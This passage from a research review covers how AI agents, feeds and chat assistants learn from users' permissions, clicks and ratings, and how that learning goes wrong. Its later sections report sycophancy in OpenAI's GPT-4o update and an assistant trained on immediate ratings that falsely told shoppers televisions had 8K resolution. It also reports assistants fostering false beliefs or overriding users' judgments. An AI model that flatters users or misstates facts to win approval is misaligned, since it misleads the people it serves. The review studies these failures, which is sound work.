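Accuracy counts wrong refusals and wrong disclosures equally, but a wrong refusal may only waste some of the user's time, while a wrong disclosure may be impossible to undo. If a wrong disclosure is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, saying yes to everything does about 2.6 times as much damage as the system with no past answers, despite being slightly more accurate.

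The system's accuracy also varied widely between people. It predicted every answer correctly for 12.7% of participants, but only 49% of the answers from one person, who shared freely about travel and health but usually refused for finance and shopping.

### Copying a mistake about what a tool needs

Wu and colleagues also collected evidence of misjudged choices. In a quarter of the permission questions, they had the assistant request some data that the tool didn't need. They also asked participants which data they thought the tools needed, so they could compare people's beliefs with the facts. The table shows how often participants agreed to share, whether always or just once:

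| | Participant thought the tool needed it | Participant thought it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The tool needed the data | 89% | 67% |
| The tool didn't need the data | 78% | 38% |

Participants shared unneeded data about twice as often when they believed the tool needed it. The comparison is rough because the two groups of requests may have involved different data, and people who believed the assistant may have been more trusting in general.

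Suppose an agent handles 100 requests for its user, and 20 of them are for unneeded data that she would think was needed. At these rates she would grant 16 of the 20, but only about 8 if she knew the truth. An agent that predicts all her decisions correctly scores 100%, but about eight times it gives away data that she would have withheld if she had known. An agent that checks what each tool needs, and then does what she would do with that knowledge, scores about 92%. Grading the agents on her past decisions therefore gives the lower score to the one that serves her better. Wu and colleagues' test wouldn't reveal this problem, because it appears to have left out the requests for unneeded data.

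This mistake is easier to correct than the shopping customer's mistake about fraud, because an agent can often find out what a tool needs. For example, a domestic flight booking may not require a passport number. The agent could check this, then predict what its user would decide if she also knew. Wu and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could train a predictor only on decisions where the participant was right about what the tool needed, and see whether it shares less unneeded data.

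### Deriving new permissions from old ones

Flemings and colleagues built ARIEL, a system that applies a user's past decisions to new requests. It extends an approval to requests that are no riskier than the one the user approved, and a refusal to requests that are at least as risky as the one she refused. For example, a user who let her agent give a bank her full Social Security number to open an account would presumably let it give the same bank part of the number for the same purpose.

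To compare risks, a language model ranks kinds of data by sensitivity, recipients by how much the user trusts them, and purposes by their relevance and safeguards. It bases the rankings on the user's past judgments and fills gaps with general norms. A simple program then finds past requests that differ from the new one in at most one respect and applies the rule to each. If the results conflict, it follows the majority. If there is a tie, or no precedent applies, the agent asks the user.

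Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two older surveys in which people had judged whether transfers of smart-home or student data were acceptable. They gave the system 60 of each person's judgments as history and tested it on 10 others. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's approvals that matched the person's with the share of the person's approvals that the system predicted. On the student data, GPT-5 scored 74.4% when it read the person's history without ARIEL and could decline to answer. With ARIEL it scored 84.8%, which closed 40.6% of the gap to a perfect score.

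However, ARIEL answered only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and left the rest to the user, while the simpler method answered 2,961. On the same 1,603 requests, GPT-5 scored 82.0% just by reading the history. Most of ARIEL's advantage therefore came from choosing which requests to answer, and fairly little came from the logic, so the headline figure overstates the benefit of the reasoning. An agent that can identify when to ask the user is still useful.

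The survey answers are closer to each person's view of what is generally acceptable than to what that person would permit. Someone might think it acceptable for professors to tell parents about a failing student's grades, and still not want her own parents to know. These views still varied a lot between people. On the smart-home data, GPT-5's F1 score for approvals was 27% when it relied on general assumptions about what is normal, and 79% when it had the person's past judgments.

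ARIEL's logic would preserve the shopping customer's mistake. If she sold a shop her full location history for two dollars off, the agent would infer that it could sell the same shop one week of her history on the same terms. It might also rank location data as less sensitive because she had given it away. But the mistake is easier to repair with ARIEL because the agent can trace each decision back to a precedent, which it couldn't do if it relied on what similar users did. If the customer learns the true odds of fraud and withdraws her original approval, the agent can find every permission that depended on it.

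Precedents can also conflict. One person in the smart-home survey objected to sharing bank details to make transactions, but accepted the same disclosure when it had no stated purpose. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 errors and found that contradictions like this caused 5 of them. They suggest letting the user resolve the contradictions, which would also give her a chance to notice a choice she had misjudged.

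### Training on other people's judgments

An agent can also learn from people other than its user. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to invent 1,350 situations in which an agent must write a message using private data. In the study, 599 people then compared two possible messages for each situation and marked whether either leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task required. In one situation, the agent had to request a grant for a community health fair, and GPT-5.5's message included the organisation's bank balance, which the funder didn't need to know.

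Tamber and colleagues used the annotations to train small models by reinforcement learning. A second model compared each new set of messages, using the annotators' comments on that situation, and its verdicts determined the reward. For one four-billion-parameter model, the share of messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. GPT-5.5 reached 70.7% without this training when its instructions stressed privacy. Counting omissions matters because another reward the team tried cut leaks by about as much but led the small model to leave out more of what the recipient needed.

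The labels reflect a social norm, because annotators judged disclosures by invented people. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can't exactly match any individual's preferences. Two annotators judging the same message agreed about 78% of the time on whether it leaked information, compared with 51% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what people want.

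Using norms does avoid some errors. Annotators had no discount to gain by approving a disclosure, so present bias had little chance to affect their judgments. But annotators can still share a false belief. If most people don't know that "anonymous" location data can reveal a home address, most annotators won't mark sharing it as a leak, no matter how many annotators there are.

A norm is most useful when a message concerns someone other than the user, because the user's preferences shouldn't decide what happens to a friend's secrets. It is less useful for the shopping customer's offer, because people can reasonably disagree about whether to sell their own location history for two dollars.

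### When an agent does the sharing

People may have different standards for an agent than for themselves. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 169 Americans nine versions of a message in each of ten situations. The versions ranged from vague and anonymous ("A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine") to detailed, with the friend's name and the support centre she attends. About half of the participants imagined a person sending the message, and the others imagined the sender's AI agent sending it automatically.

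Participants weren't significantly less willing overall to accept messages from an agent, but they objected more to names and other identifying details. When people shared information about themselves without an agent, identifying details did not clearly affect acceptance. With an agent, senders were about 24 percentage points less willing to accept messages that named them, unless the message was very detailed. When recipients got news about someone else from an agent, they accepted named messages 13 to 15 points less often, but detailed anonymous ones 14 to 16 points more often.

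An agent that learns from the emails its user has written may therefore name people more freely than she would want. Guo and colleagues warn against deciding what to disclose from past sharing alone. They also found that a participant's judgments of the nine versions in one situation matched those in another only 64% of the time. Two people who judged the same situation from the same position agreed 59% of the time, so a person's own record was only a slightly better guide than a stranger's answer. The situations all involved breaches of ordinary privacy norms, which probably made people's judgments harder to predict than those about the routine requests in Wu and colleagues' study.

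Of these studies, this one came closest to collecting informed judgments. Participants saw the exact words the recipient would read, which people who approve a request for "contacts" or "location" rarely see. But they still had to guess what the recipient would do with the information, and they faced no consequences for saying they felt comfortable.

### Predicting people from a description

A new user has no record of decisions, so an agent might start from a description of her. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested this with 1,000 people from five earlier surveys, including Wu and colleagues'. They gave nine language models various combinations of a person's demographics, experience with AI and general privacy attitudes, and had them predict that person's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, compared with about 36% when it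 was given no information about the person. Larger models and longer reasoning made little difference.

This result is not comparable with Wu and colleagues' 85.1%, because the models had no past decisions to learn from and usually had to match an exact answer on a four- or five-point scale instead of choosing between yes and no. Still, both studies suggest descriptions are a weak substitute for past decisions. In Wu and colleagues' test, answers to between one and four questions raised accuracy by almost 11 points.

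People's stated privacy attitudes alone often predicted their answers less well than their experience with AI did. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox. But the "behaviour" in their data also consists of questionnaire answers, such as whether it is acceptable to share health information or how often people remember giving a chatbot their location. The mismatch is therefore largely between answers to general and specific questions, as Solove's account of the paradox would predict.

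### The case for prediction

Without a predictor, a tired user often has to answer every request. By Wu and colleagues' figures, an agent that acts only when it is confident would handle about 26 of every 100 requests and get one or two of those wrong. The user might well make more mistakes than that on the same requests, given that most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Using the agent would also leave the user more attention for the other 74.

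Predicting what a user would permit also preserves the user's own standard. Some people want to share much more than the norm and others much less, and an agent that overrides every choice it considers mistaken could treat any unusual preference as an error. Copying a user's decisions seems a sensible default when errors do little harm and the user would soon notice them. Such cases also tend to be easier to predict. Wu and colleagues' system was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59% of the time about payment details, where most of its errors were refusals of requests that people would have granted.

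Flemings and colleagues suggest that the agent occasionally pass a request to the user even when it is confident in its prediction, to find out whether her preferences have changed. Before she answers, the agent could also explain what the recipient may do with the data and what is known about the risk, to check whether she misjudged earlier choices. If the shopping customer then refuses an offer that the agent expected her to accept, it should stop relying on her earlier acceptances and ask whether she wants to withdraw them. Researchers could grade agents on how well they predict these informed answers instead of old clicks.

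## Ratings and clicks in chat assistants and social feeds

A social feed records which posts a user opens, replies to or lingers on, and the developer of a chat assistant records which answers get a thumbs up. Both can repeat the shopping assistant's error on a much larger scale. A user may click on a post only because it was hard to ignore, or rate an answer highly only because it sounded good at the time.

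### When more engagement means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model people who scroll longer than they want to. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may want more chips, or may be hoping the host will put the chips out of reach.

In the model, two systems share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive, and whenever an item hooks it, she moves on to the next item without thinking. System 2 weighs costs and benefits, but it can end the visit only when system 1 isn't hooked. Four numbers matter:

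- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that it gets nothing from the feed, but system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items. Therefore

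items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

She visits only if she expects the benefit to be positive. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants five items per visit:

| Chance that an item hooks her | Items viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 92% | 0 | 0, because she stops visiting |

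A company that tracks only the length of a user's visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts users to keep going) varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. This happens even though the company in the model wants to make users happy and assumes that happier users stay longer.

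Longer visits sometimes do mean that a user benefits more. If better posts raise q to 0.9 and nothing hooks her, she views 10 items on average and her benefit doubles to 20. But if a feed keeps q at 0.8 and hooks her 83% of the time, she also views 10 items on average, and her benefit is only 5. The company can't tell these feeds apart by average visit length.

Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If v rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, her benefit peaks when p is about 55%, while engagement peaks at about 94%, where she no longer benefits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed isn't the most beneficial one, either it is more moreish or it holds system 2's interest for longer with less valuable items, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. Engagement is a good guide to benefit when nothing is very moreish and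 all the content is about equally valuable.

A company could estimate a feed's moreishness by asking people how long they meant to stay. If they wanted five items and viewed nine, moreishness is about 80%. The company could then add reminders to take a break. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no value, hooks nobody and leaves system 2's interest intact. On the feed with 90% moreishness, visits would shrink from 14 items to about 10, and the user's benefit would rise from 1 to about 5. On a feed that never hooks her, the same reminders would lower her benefit from 10 to 9.4.

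Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption. They also assume that she can accurately predict how much she will benefit from a visit, so she quits once the feed becomes bad for her. A user who underestimates how easily she gets hooked would keep visiting even though it left her worse off, and the company would never see the sudden drop in visits that might have alerted it to the problem.

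### Clicks compared with what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people want the posts that an engagement-based feed selects. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described its tone and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

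The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
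| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. But participants rated that feed barely better overall than one with no personalised ranking, and worse for politics. A learner that relied on engagement would infer that people want angry political tweets, even though many say they don't.

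Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed, and less partisanship and hostility. But these reductions came mostly from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. The third feed's effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from that of the engagement-based feed.

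People may therefore choose a calmer feed that also shows them fewer opposing views. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed had much less hostile content and didn't show people more from their own side. However, this method adds a goal that the designer chose and users hadn't stated.

Nobody used the third feed while browsing, so the experiment can't show whether people would enjoy it or soon leave. The tweets also came from a small pool, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. With a larger pool, people might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side.

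### A reply that means "no"

Actions on a feed can also be misinterpreted, just as closing a cookie banner can be wrongly counted as consent. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They asked users what they valued, such as tradition, caring or independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts.

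Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm favoured ones that expressed other values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study, the posts the algorithm favoured slightly matched Republicans' values.

Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked and reposted mostly fitted their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly the other way. People often reply to argue. Twitter's algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to code the company published in 2023. The algorithm may therefore show people more of the kind of posts they argue with, and count their further replies as evidence that they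 enjoy those posts.

Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally. They analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, but replies made up only about 7% of people's recorded actions. A company could check cheaply by asking some users, just after they reply to a post, whether they want to see more like it.

### Ratings given too early

People usually rate a chat assistant's answer before they act on it. A user who asks which television to buy can rate the answer as soon as she has read it, days before the television arrives. Her rating depends on her expectations, which the assistant has just influenced. The shopping customer was already wrong about fraud before her assistant learned from her, but training on early ratings can reward an assistant for creating false beliefs.

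In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI didn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

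The same bias affected the tests before release. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if user tests look good.

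OpenAI still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up, like a "yes" to a permission prompt, is harder to interpret. It may mean the answer was correct, or only that it was agreeable.

### Harmful conversations that people like

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that the government is stalking her, declare her partner "toxic", or write every message she sends him.

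AI models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of them. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

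Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment and was consistent across subjects. In a separate test on invented prompts, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes chose the more disempowering answer.

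The ratings don't prove that people liked the disempowering part. A user in distress may be grateful for a sympathetic conversation and give it a thumbs-up despite one piece of bad advice. Nobody knows how she would have rated the conversation if the assistant had challenged her. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some people may want to defer to an assistant. But a developer who trains on these ratings without correcting for disempowering conversations would probably get more of them.

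Some users later told Claude what had happened. Those who had sent messages Claude wrote for them often immediately regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them. Waiting before asking for a rating would therefore help more with regretted messages than with false beliefs.

### Judging an answer by its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings after people have seen what an answer leads to. Letting people suffer the results of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so their method, called hindsight simulation, uses a second AI model to predict the outcome after a user talks to an assistant and makes a decision. The rater sees this prediction before judging the conversation.

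If users rate an assistant before they see the outcome, it can score higher by making them too optimistic. Having users rate it after seeing a simulated outcome removes this incentive, even if the prediction is imperfect, as long as the model that predicts the outcome doesn't rely on what the assistant told them.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, an assistant could see the prices and features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. In the shopping task, a user might need a television with 8K resolution. She scored −1 if she bought one without 8K and 0 if she bought nothing. If she bought a suitable one, her score was the lowest suitable price divided by the price she paid, so she scored 0.8 if she paid $500 when the cheapest suitable set was $400.

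A language model simulated the users and raters in training, and the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. When they trained an assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the user's actual score fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. An assistant trained with hindsight said that none did, and this training raised both satisfaction and the user's score.

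Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two finished assistants:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have no reason to choose the better assistant. The benefits also extended beyond shopping. On a privacy benchmark, the original model refused 62% of the time. The rate was 58% after training on shopping advice with immediate ratings and 71% after training with hindsight.

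These tasks suit the method unusually well, because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the buyer finds out at once. The shopping customer's offer is harder for the method. If raters compare accepting $3 with refusing it and see one simulated outcome each time, accepting looks $3 better in the 95% of cases without fraud. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, raters would prefer accepting in about 90% of all comparisons, and a learner would value the offer at about +$2.25, although its expected value is −$7. The learner can infer from the comparisons how often accepting turns out badly, but almost nothing about the size of the $200 loss. Raters would need to see the whole range of outcomes together, say 95 customers who gained $3 and 5 who lost $197.

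Someone also has to know that the chance of fraud is 5%, or the simulation will repeat the customer's mistake. People don't always learn from real outcomes either, because users with the confirmation bias that Biechy and colleagues modelled would miss many bad results.

### What raters believe about the system

Raters can also misjudge the abilities of the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car often swerves, training it on her choice could cause it to drive off the cliff.

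They adapt the noisily rational model to include such beliefs:

P(prefer clip 1) ∝ exp(α · total advantage of the actions in clip 1)

Here α plays the same role as β. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. The rater calculates it from how she imagines the agent will act afterwards. Her beliefs are ideal if the resulting choices train the best agent possible with the available clips.

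Dandekar and colleagues prove that a rater's mistaken beliefs lower the agent's expected reward by at most δ/(1 − γ). Here δ is the rater's largest error about the value of an action, and γ is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the one before. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that raters make no random errors.

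They tested this in a gridworld with two cliffs, using simulated raters and agents that moved at random some of the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, the average reward was −7.4 with raters who knew this and −8.5 with raters who assumed it had perfect control. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better with raters who assumed perfect control (3.1 against 1.5).

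In one experiment, some people first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. After quality checks, the analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about.

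A learner could easily mistake these beliefs for values. A rater who prefers cautious driving may care strongly about safety, or she may think this car is clumsy. Someone who prefers a chat assistant that asks before sending each email may want control, or may expect the assistant to make mistakes. Only a preference based on expected mistakes should change as the assistant improves. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of the system's current behaviour, because showing only flattering examples would manipulate them.

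### Second-guessing the user

AI companies now publish documents that set a broader target than high ratings. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 directs its models to serve what people value, and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of that. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make their own decisions and to care about their long-term well-being. But writing down a target doesn't ensure that training achieves it. An earlier Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

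A broader target also lets an assistant overrule its user. If it discounts her thumbs-up as a mistake, it may be imposing its own view, which is the paternalism that critics of behavioural economics object to. Sharma and colleagues likewise argue that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, even if the aim is to help her. By their definition, an assistant that tells a woman to stay with her partner because relationships matter can do as much harm as one that tells her to leave.

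The objection is weaker when users set the standard themselves than when a designer sets it for them. Someone who asks for a television with 8K resolution can judge the assistant's advice by that requirement once the television arrives. When a designer decides that people should see less angry political content, some users may still want to know what angry people are saying, and some may consider an evening of arguing online worthwhile.

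A company could reduce the risk of imposing its views by asking people again later, for example whether they are glad they sent a message the assistant wrote. If a user is still happy with the message after a week, that is good evidence that it suited her, even if the assistant would have advised against it. Asking again won't help someone who still believes the government is stalking her, because she would probably approve of the conversation again. The assistant can tell her that it sees no evidence of stalking without judging her values.
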